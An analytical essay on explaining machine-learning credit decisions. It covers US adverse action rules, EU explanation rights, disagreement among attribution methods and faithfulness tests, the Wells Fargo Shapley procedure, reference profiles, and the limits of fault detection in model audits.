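Regulation B is older than modern machine learning, and lenders wanted to know whether they could use models they did not understand. The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse action, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. An endnote warned that explanation methods applied after the decision only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

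A second circular, in 2023, addressed lenders' question of whether they could rely on the checklist of reasons on Regulation B's sample forms when they used AI. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) summarises the answer as "in many circumstances, no". If the real factor isn't on the list, ticking the closest match gives an inaccurate reason.

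The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency set aside during a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The circulars had interpreted Regulation B without changing it, so lenders still had to give accurate, specific reasons. But Regulation B's notice provisions do not mention approximations of models. The CFPB had inferred the duty to validate them, which appeared in an endnote, from the requirement of accuracy. A lender could now accept that its reasons must be accurate and still dispute how much checking that requires.

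The agency then changed the regulation itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes designed for particular disadvantaged groups. None of these changes altered the notices. Under the effects test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a practice hit one group harder and the lender could not justify it. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

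The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. A lender with no wish to discriminate might use a model that relies on postcodes because they predict default, and refuse many more Black applicants as a result. On July 20, a refused applicant could have argued that the postcode was an unlawful ground under Regulation B's effects test, and the lender would have had to justify using it. On July 22, the model would compute the same score and an accurate notice would give the same reason, but the applicant could no longer make that argument under the regulation. No explanation of the model could reveal this change, because only the standard for an acceptable reason changed.

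Even after the change, a lender may not deliberately use postcodes as a stand-in for race, and the Fair Housing Act may still cover unintended effects in mortgage lending. Four organisations have sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027.

Another rule, of May 1, 2026, received less attention. It removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, as the CFPB explains. A business can still learn why a lender refused it, but regulators lose data they could have used to look for patterns across thousands of refusals.

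### The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, concluded that the law was unclear and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle it.

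The Court did so on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data.

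The Court also held that a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. Few applicants could understand either, though an engineer might value both. For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it goes further than a US notice. Where Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence", the explanation the Court suggested would tell the applicant that three years at her address, instead of one, would have changed the outcome.

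The Court linked the explanation to the customer's right under the GDPR to contest an automated decision, which they can hardly use without understanding the decision. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must give the explanation, not the company that built it. The right also applies when a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right may not. Article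 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is debatable whether the delay covers it.

The Court and the CFPB both use the word "actually", and both ask for the basis of a real decision. Neither they nor Article 86 prescribe an explanation method. If several methods give different accounts of the same refusal, these texts do little to help a lender choose which account to send.

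### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors, unlike the applicant, want to know whether a model could endanger the bank or its customers, so they look at the model as a whole. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that supervisors' rules on model risk seldom mention explainability. The rules imply it by requiring banks to document their models, monitor their performance and have independent staff validate them, all of which is hard when nobody understands the model.

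The same paper finds the common explanation methods inadequate, partly because their results can be unstable. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank controls the risk in other ways. For example, a supervisor could restrict such models to certain kinds of loan, or set a minimum for the capital a bank must hold against losses, regardless of the model's output. US policy has moved in a similar direction. Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that the federal banking agencies have revised their guidance on model risk to be more flexible and rely more on general principles.

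This may be sensible for capital, where a floor limits the damage even if nobody knows why the model went wrong. It helps a refused applicant much less, because she needs to know about one decision. She can't learn from a safeguard on the bank's total losses whether the lender used a wrong address.

### Explaining to an opponent

Different readers need different things from an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues add that the people who produce it may not want its readers to learn much. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging and scientific research, where everyone has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the reader have opposed interests. Engineers debugging a model want an accurate explanation, because a flattering one would leave the fault in place. A bank that has refused a loan and expects the applicant to allege discrimination would prefer an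 explanation that gives her nothing to contest.

People often cope with this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly. A doctor whose explanations keep turning out wrong loses her patients' trust, which gives her a reason to be careful. But Bordt and colleagues point out that this works only if the patients can test what she tells them and the relationship lasts. A refused borrower usually gets one letter and cannot test it.

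The argument would be weaker if each decision had one correct explanation, because the law could then simply require it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true reason" for its output, because the output depends on all the inputs at once and there is no single mathematically correct way to divide the credit among them. One method might measure how much small changes in each feature affect the output, while another compares the applicant with a reference group, and both can be accurate about what they measure.

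### How much explanations of one decision can differ

To show how much room this leaves, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict from twelve features whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The model was right 87% of the time. They then applied four attribution methods, two of them versions of SHAP, to its prediction for one person. The standard version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, put the most weight on capital gains.

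Bordt and colleagues accept the objection that these methods were never meant to measure the same thing, and consider it their point, since a bank can defend any of the four. The size of the disagreement varies, and for some people the methods gave very similar results. They selected the people in their main charts from the first few records in each test set, so the charts establish that large disagreements occur on ordinary data, but they can't show how often a lender would find a useful one.

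Counterfactual explanations offer even more choice. On a German credit dataset with twenty features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. Each could be true, meaning that the stated change would reverse the model's decision. In a cooperative setting this variety is helpful, because an applicant could choose the change that is easiest for her. But if the lender chooses, it can tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan and leave out that a different postcode would have too.

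The explanation also depends on which model the lender built. Bordt and colleagues trained two models of different types on the German credit data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical individual on whom the models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from the first model also worked for the second. With data on diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. A developer with two equally good models can therefore choose between them partly for the explanations they produce, and an examiner would struggle to object to either model.

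A reader may also be unable to tell from an explanation that a model is badly wrong. Bordt and colleagues trained one breast cancer classifier on correct diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP attributions for the same patient were hard to tell apart. An engineer would see the difference from the accuracy figures, but someone who received only the explanation would not have them.

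The last source of ambiguity is the reference data. Bordt and colleagues used an artificial example with two groups, which could stand for men and women applying for credit. They explained one person's result twice, comparing that person first with members of the same group and then with everyone. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to the other. A lender accused of treating women differently could compare each woman only with other women, and the attributions might then show little sign of the difference.

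In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists and compared leading explanation methods on several kinds of data. They found that the methods often disagree, and that practitioners who run into these disagreements in their everyday work tend to resolve them with their own rules of thumb. This does little harm inside an engineering team, because a retest can expose a bad choice. Such rules are harder to defend when the chosen explanation goes into a legal notice.

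None of this requires a lender to lie, although researchers have shown that a provider can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Bordt and colleagues probably overstate the conflict in one respect, because a large lender deals with its regulator for years and faces penalties for false notices, which gives it better incentives than someone who sends a single letter. But those penalties only deter inaccurate reasons, and the lender can still choose among accurate ones. Conflicts of interest can also arise inside a company. A team that needs its bank's auditors to approve a model may be tempted to show them the most reassuring chart, even though it wanted the truth when it was debugging the same model.

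### Replies to the argument

A regulator could reduce this freedom by requiring each lender to commit, before it refuses anyone, to one method, one reference group and one rule for how many reasons to give. In the scorecard example, a lender that had committed to comparing applicants with those who just passed could not switch to the other average when "time in job" looked like an awkward reason to give. Regulation B already limits the choice partly, because it describes two acceptable methods and allows others only if their results are substantially similar to those of either.

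A lender that commits to an explanation procedure in advance can't pick an explanation for each applicant, but it can still pick a procedure that it expects to give convenient answers in most cases, or choose between two equally accurate models on the same basis. Someone also has to justify the procedure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure that a US bank has proposed for adverse action notices, and finds that the legal setting supports some of the choices in the procedure and leaves others open.

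Another reply is to give an independent examiner access to the model. Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access. At the lower level, the examiner can submit any applicant's data, real or invented, and receive the decision and the explanation. She can then check that the explanations at least fit the decisions, for example by changing the feature an explanation names. At the higher level, she also sees the source code and training data, so she can confirm that the lender used a standard method with sensible settings. She still can't establish that the lender picked the correct explanation from several sensible ones, because on this view no single explanation is correct. An examination with full access also takes a great deal of skilled labour, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside team could always retrace the work of a large development team.

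They conclude, more radically, that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the lender's explanations and should test the model directly. She could assemble her own set of applicants and compare approval rates between groups. If the model approves 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, she has found a disparity that the lender had no reason to mention in an explanation.

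Direct testing is the best way to learn how a model treats groups, but Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless once an examiner can test the model herself. A model with hundreds of features allows far more tests than anyone could run, and an explanation may suggest which to run first, as it does for an engineer. The danger comes mainly from letting the lender choose the explanation, and an examiner can avoid this by applying the explanation methods herself. Bordt and colleagues come close to accepting this when they note that her tests may resemble explanation algorithms and that what matters is who designs them.

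One common fairness test of this kind compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, but nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Since July 2026, unequal approval rates have also no longer been enough to establish a violation under Regulation B, whatever the lender's justification for them. To show that a lender deliberately used postcodes as a proxy for race, an examiner needs evidence of why its staff put them into the model. She is more likely to find it in their emails and design documents than in the model's outputs.

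Babic and his fellow panellist Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard would move attention away from explanations altogether. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that both thought people put too much value on mechanistic accounts of AI. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because they trust the regulatory process that tested them. The comparison with medicine suits a hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic model. It fits credit less well, because a lender can make a mistake about one applicant even if its model has passed every test, and the applicant needs some account of her own case to find it.

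Lenders could instead use models simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, though they knew of no research testing these models in adversarial settings. A readable model removes one serious problem because its factor scores are the actual calculation, not an approximation of it. But the four-factor scorecard was also readable, and two acceptable methods still gave the applicant entirely different reasons.

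## Faithfulness: what an explanation is tested against

A lender that must give accurate reasons for refusing a loan needs a way to check them. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, most of which change the model's input and measure the effect on its output. The tests change different things and count different results as success, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another without anyone having made a mistake.

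### Three tests that can disagree

Write $x$ for an applicant's data and $s(x)$ for the score behind the decision, such as the model's probability of refusing her. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed a test for feature attributions. The numbers in an attribution should predict how far the score moves when the features change. Infidelity measures the error in that prediction:

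$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester specifies. The term $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

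The other two tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. They apply to rationales, which pick out part of the input as important without giving it a number. For a rationale $R$,

$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps only the rest. Sufficiency is the score lost on $x^{R}$, and a low value is good because it means the selected features were nearly enough to produce the output. Comprehensiveness is the score lost on $x^{\setminus R}$, and a high value is good because it means the output depended on the selected features.

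Suppose an applicant has a past bankruptcy, a short credit history and high debt. The table shows an invented model's refusal score when we keep some of these problems in her data and replace the others with the values of a reference applicant who has none of them.

| Problems left in the data | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Short history and high debt | 0.70 |
| Bankruptcy and short history | 0.60 |
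| Bankruptcy and high debt | 0.60 |
| Bankruptcy only | 0.50 |
| Short history only | 0.10 |
| High debt only | 0.10 |
| None | 0 |

One explanation gives "bankruptcy" as the reason for refusal and another gives "short history". The sufficiency of "bankruptcy" is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and that of "short history" is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so "bankruptcy" is more faithful on this test, where lower is better. "Short history" is more faithful on comprehensiveness, because removing the short history lowers the score by 0.30 and removing the bankruptcy lowers it by only 0.20. The tests disagree because the bankruptcy has a larger effect by itself, while the short history has a larger effect in combination with the applicant's other problems.

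Which of two explanations has the lower infidelity can depend on the changes the tester chooses. The Shapley values in this example are 0.40 for bankruptcy and 0.25 for each of the other two problems. An alternative attribution gives each problem the amount the score falls when that problem alone is removed, which is 0.20 for bankruptcy and 0.30 for each of the others. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the alternative predicts every fall exactly, so its infidelity is 0, against 0.015 for the Shapley values. If the tester removes all three at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 0.90 and have an infidelity of 0, while the alternative predicts 0.80 and has an infidelity of 0.01. Yeh and colleagues call infidelity an objective metric, but it is objective only once someone has chosen the changes. They also show that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity,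 each for its own kind of change.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, constructs a four-feature model and three explanations of one output. Each explanation ranks first on a different one of the three tests. The model is ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Tests for explanations written in ordinary language also disagree on real data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two of these tests on explanations from four language models answering commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset. The two tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

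### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in one form to find out where they differ:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

To test an explanation $e$, the tester draws comparisons $\omega$ from a distribution $\nu$, gives each a score $\ell$ based on the model's response, and combines the scores with a rule $\mathcal{A}$. The test's designer has to decide which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the scores.

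| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from the tester's distribution | The score moves as far as the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, reset to a reference | The score falls further for groups with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The same input without the selected features | The score falls | None needed |
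| Sufficiency | The same input with only the selected features | The score stays high | None needed |

Faithfulness tests differ in which score changes they count as success, and this matters when a feature helped the applicant. Suppose she has a steady job, and removing it from her data raises the refusal score. An explanation that names her job then scores worse on comprehensiveness. It scores better on another test, the prediction gap on important features, which counts a change in either direction as success. An engineer who wants a list of influential features could reasonably use the prediction gap, but it would be a poor check on a letter meant to tell the applicant what counted against her.

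The combining rule matters if people use the sizes of the attributions. If all three of the rival attributions in the bankruptcy example are doubled, they still correlate perfectly with the actual falls, but their infidelity, measured by removing one problem at a time, rises from 0 to 0.073. The doubled attributions still rank the problems correctly but would mislead anyone who used them to predict how much the applicant would gain by fixing one.

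### Whether the use should decide

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no test is correct in general, because an explanation of this kind does not make a definite claim until someone puts it to use. If a lender gives "bankruptcy" as the reason for a refusal, it could mean that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy or that the bankruptcy was enough to cause it. Each claim can be true or false of the model. Comprehensiveness tests the first, and sufficiency tests the second. Requiring the lender to be accurate doesn't determine which claim it is making. To settle that, Shanklin and colleagues look at the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose and the purposes of disclosure.

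They consider two other ways to account for the disagreement. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as with fairness, or the tests might be imperfect measurements of one quantity. They reject the first because all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's scores on particular inputs, and the second because each test defines its own quantity exactly. Their reply to the first is weaker than it looks because they only admitted tests that compare scores. They could hardly have found a rival that requires an explanation to match the model's internal computation, a view they mention themselves. Their argument from the ambiguity of "bankruptcy" is better because it does not have this problem.

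Other researchers treat faithfulness as a single fact that a test detects well or badly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used edited language models to check which tests detect it. For example, they would edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher. They tried seven tests on four tasks, and every test often failed to beat random guessing.

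An explanation that mentions Berlin is wrong about the London model, and a test that misses this error is useless to engineers, regulators and applicants. But the method works only on pairs in which one explanation is known to be wrong. Both explanations in the bankruptcy example are right about something, so editing the model to create a known answer would not tell a lender which one to send.

Another candidate for the correct test comes from logic. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output, whatever the values of the others, and judges SHAP scores by that standard. The definition is precise and needs no random changes, but it doesn't always show which feature mattered most. If the lender in the bankruptcy example refuses everyone with a score above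 0.55, any two of the three problems guarantee refusal and no single one does, so all three are relevant and the definition gives no reason to put one ahead of another.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, side with those who would start from how an explanation will be used. They want researchers to find out what information people need, define that need as a formal problem and only then design a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues also call for rigorous goals, but acknowledge the objection that such work may take years while quick methods can help practitioners now. That objection is stronger for debugging than for legal notices.

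### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It uses the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the applicant will default. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

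The lender picks an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the log-odds difference between the applicant and the reference among the factors. It then names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues test the procedure on an invented applicant with four problems. Her short credit history and high utilization (the share of her available credit she uses) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Her delinquency (overdue payments) adds 3, and her recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Changing her history lowers the log-odds by 4 if her utilization is high and by 0 if it is low, so its share is half of 4, or 2. Utilization also gets a share of 2, by the same reasoning.

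| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The shares add up to 9.5, the full difference from the reference. Based on these shares, a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either listed one. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's cutoff, correcting her utilization alone would get her the loan, but correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. If the lender's record of her utilization is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

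Whether the notice is faithful depends on the measure. Delinquency and inquiries are the most sufficient pair of factors, because by themselves they account for 5.5 of the 9.5 in log-odds. The most comprehensive pairs are delinquency with either short history or high utilization, since correcting both factors in either pair removes 7. Ranking the factors by their separate effects would produce a third notice, listing short history and high utilization, though correcting both removes only 4.

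Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo ranking is equivalent to a faithfulness test. The tester resets groups of factors to the reference values and calculates the correlation between the fall in log-odds and the fraction of the notice's factors that the group contains. Groups of one or three factors count twice as much as pairs in this example. A notice listing delinquency and inquiries gets a correlation of 0.69, and one listing short history and high utilization gets 0.43. A lender could truthfully report that its notice got the highest possible score on this test, but would still have to explain why the test suits a notice.

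One advantage is that it does not count the joint effect twice. That matters if the "principal reasons" in Regulation B are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference in score, but the regulation doesn't define them that way or require a notice to contain any shares. Adverse action notices are also supposed to help people correct errors and improve their credit, which favours listing factors whose correction would make a large difference. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice do not settle this choice.

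### Why single corrections can mislead too

Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone can also fail. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model that adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. An applicant with both problems can correct one and still face the whole penalty. Each factor then has a separate effect of zero, so the ranking would omit the penalty from the notice.

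If short history or high utilization alone is enough to trigger the full penalty of 4, whichever is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley share of 2. The shares were the same in the original case, where the two problems were harmful only together. The Shapley shares therefore don't distinguish the two models, even though the applicant would need to correct only one problem in the original model and both in this one.

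A lender could avoid part of the difficulty by treating the two factors as one. Nair and colleagues already combine strongly correlated factors, such as several measures of late payment. If a lender combined history and utilization because they interact, the combined factor would have a share of 4 in both models and would come first in the notice. The applicant would know to look at history and utilization, but not whether she had to fix one or both.

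Real credit data suggest this problem is common. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, calculated how often a refused applicant could get approved by changing one feature, within limits such as not becoming younger. On a home-equity loan dataset with a logistic regression model, 41.0% of refused applicants could get approved this way. Another 36.8% had to change several features together, and 22.2% could not get approved by any permitted change. Among explanations that listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores, 77.3% contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. For LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

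These figures partly reflect the model, because no list could have offered a successful single change to more than 41.0% of the applicants. SHAP did so for 22.7%, a little over half of those it could have helped. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's share only to 29.7%. Even a useful feature can mislead if the explanation doesn't say how much to change it. In another dataset, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit and would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Cheon and colleagues recommend separately handling people who need to change several things at once and those who cannot change the decision at all.

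### What the engineer, the regulator and the applicant need

In the Wells Fargo case, the engineer needs to know that history and utilization interact. She may suspect that the model has learned something false about people with their first credit card. A list with 2 beside each factor won't show her whether the effect requires both problems or either one is enough. She can find out by running the model four times, with neither problem, each one alone, and both.

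A regulator checking for discrimination has to ask whether a protected characteristic, or a proxy for one, changed the decision. A short credit history could be a proxy for age. The Wells Fargo notice doesn't list credit history length, but with the cutoff 3.5 below the applicant's score, a long history would reverse the refusal. The regulator needs to compare decisions under short and long histories for many applicants, regardless of where a notice ranks the factor.

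Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, builds an audit around such comparisons. It replaces a candidate's protected characteristics and their proxies with the values of an advantaged group, leaves qualifications unchanged, and flags the case if the decision changes. Barach also tried ranking decisions by the fraction of the total attribution that went to protected features. On census data, the probability that this ranking put a changed decision above an unchanged one was 0.265, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking by the size of the change in score gave 0.963, although this measure had an advantage because Barach used the same substitution to identify the changed decisions. The fraction did badly because it ignores how close someone is to the cutoff, so it can be large even for a candidate who would have failed anyway.

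A feature's effect on the score may still not reveal what the model uses it for. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure and not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Removing age makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that names age scores well on tests that remove features, although age by itself carries no information about the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to sex as a sign of ability, or to correct another measurement that differs between men and women. A regulator would need to study the training data to find out which, while an engineer who only wants to delete unused features just needs to know whether the model uses this one.

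The applicant needs to know which entries to check for errors and which changes would get her the loan. Her list should include history and utilization, with a note that correcting either one is enough. She has little use for a precise division of the 9.5 among the four factors.

### Choosing the reference profile

All the numbers in the Wells Fargo case come from comparing the applicant with someone who has none of the four problems. Suppose the lender instead picks an approved applicant who has a short history but no other problem. As in the earlier loan example, the share for short history falls to 0 because both applicants have one, and utilization gets the whole joint effect of 4.

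| Factor | Reference with no problems | Reference with a short history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reasons in a two-reason notice | Delinquency, inquiries | High utilization, delinquency |

The two reference applicants have the same score because, in this model, a short history counts against an applicant only when utilization is high. Comparing against the second produces a more useful notice for the applicant, but it is worse for a regulator concerned about age because the explanation leaves out history.

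Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference point open and list several options, including a profile of typical values and the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved. The nearest point shows the applicant the smallest change needed for approval, but it differs from person to person, which makes it harder to explain to many customers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

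Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a notice narrows the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the reference should be an approved applicant, preferably one close to the cutoff, to show how far the refused applicant fell short. Only one of the two methods the CFPB describes for Regulation B uses such applicants.

An example in the Wells Fargo paper shows what can happen with a more distant reference. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted default probability is above 25%. The applicant's is 29.4%, and the reference's is 1.6%. In log-odds, the applicant missed the cutoff by about 0.22, but the procedure divides up the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. Nearly all of that difference separates an applicant who would barely pass from one who would pass easily.

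Even among applicants who only just passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared a simulated applicant with two such groups. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample, the leading reason was her delinquency. It became her use of credit when she was compared with people whose records, including their delinquencies, were more like hers, because they were using only 27% of their available credit on average. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov point out that the Shapley formula does not determine which group to use.

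Users have reasons to choose different references. An applicant who cannot erase an old delinquency may learn more from a comparison with people who passed despite having one. A regulator comparing the treatment of two groups needs a reference from the advantaged group with the same qualifications as the applicant. Barach rejects the average candidate as a reference. The better reason to do so is that discrimination law is concerned with whether this person would have been treated differently as a member of the other group, and an average of the two groups does not represent anyone's treatment. Barach's own reason is that the average could register bias in a decision that used no protected information. That cannot be right, because replacing protected features with any values has no effect on a model that ignores them.

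If the applicant's notice contains only a list of factors, she has no way to tell whom the lender compared her with.

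## Completeness: finding one fault and ruling out the rest

A notice that lists delinquency and credit inquiries may be faithful to the lender's model but omit the short credit history that a regulator needed to know about. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to establish. An engineer who finds one real fault can fix it, which is useful even if nine others remain. But someone who certifies that the model is safe or fair is wrong if even one serious fault remains.

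Most debugging starts from a visible error, while an overseer who approves a model implicitly makes a claim about errors nobody has seen. But this division isn't strict, since a regulator needs only one serious fault to refuse approval, and an engineer deciding whether a model is ready for release needs to know that none is left.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. In a model with ten faults, it finds six on average. The chance that it finds at least one is $1-0.4^{10}$, or 99.99%, so the engineer almost certainly gets something to fix. The chance that it finds all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

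Now suppose an overseer puts the chance that a model has a single serious fault at 10%, and the same tool finds nothing. Let $\pi$ be her initial probability and $d$ the tool's detection rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the fault anyway:

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx4.3\%$$

Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault, and the tool misses it in 40 of them. The other 900 are sound, so 940 models get a clean result, and 40 of those (about 4.3%) are faulty. If the tool caught 95% of faults, it would miss only five, and about 0.6% of the 905 models with a clean result would be faulty. A detection rate that is excellent for debugging can therefore be weak for certification.

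An overseer who is unsure of the detection rate should use its average over the possibilities. For example, a tool might catch 95% of faults of the kinds its makers tested it on and none of any other kind. If a serious fault is equally likely to be of a tested or an untested kind, the average rate is 47.5%, and a clean result leaves a 5.5% chance of a fault, ten times what the 95% rate implies. Improving the tool on the tested kinds hardly helps, because even a perfect score would leave a 5.3% chance.

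An overseer can sometimes estimate a tool's detection rate by comparing the faults it finds with those found by a second tool. Suppose one tool finds six faults in a model, and a second, working separately, finds five, including three of the same ones. The first tool caught three of the second tool's five, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of about ten faults, two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that faults one tool misses are no harder for the other to find. If both tools catch the same obvious faults, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. If neither tool finds anything, there is no overlap from which to estimate the rate.

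### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Some faults stay hidden because they make a model look good. Lee and colleagues describe popular datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations could do better. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class. In one version, the signal was a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children below puberty, and in others it was stripes or a blurred background. The networks learned to rely on the signal. Adding it to an image from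 another class switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

When the researchers chose images that contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap of the tag alone. All four did poorly on the blurred background. They also put weight on the tag when explaining a sound network that ignored it.

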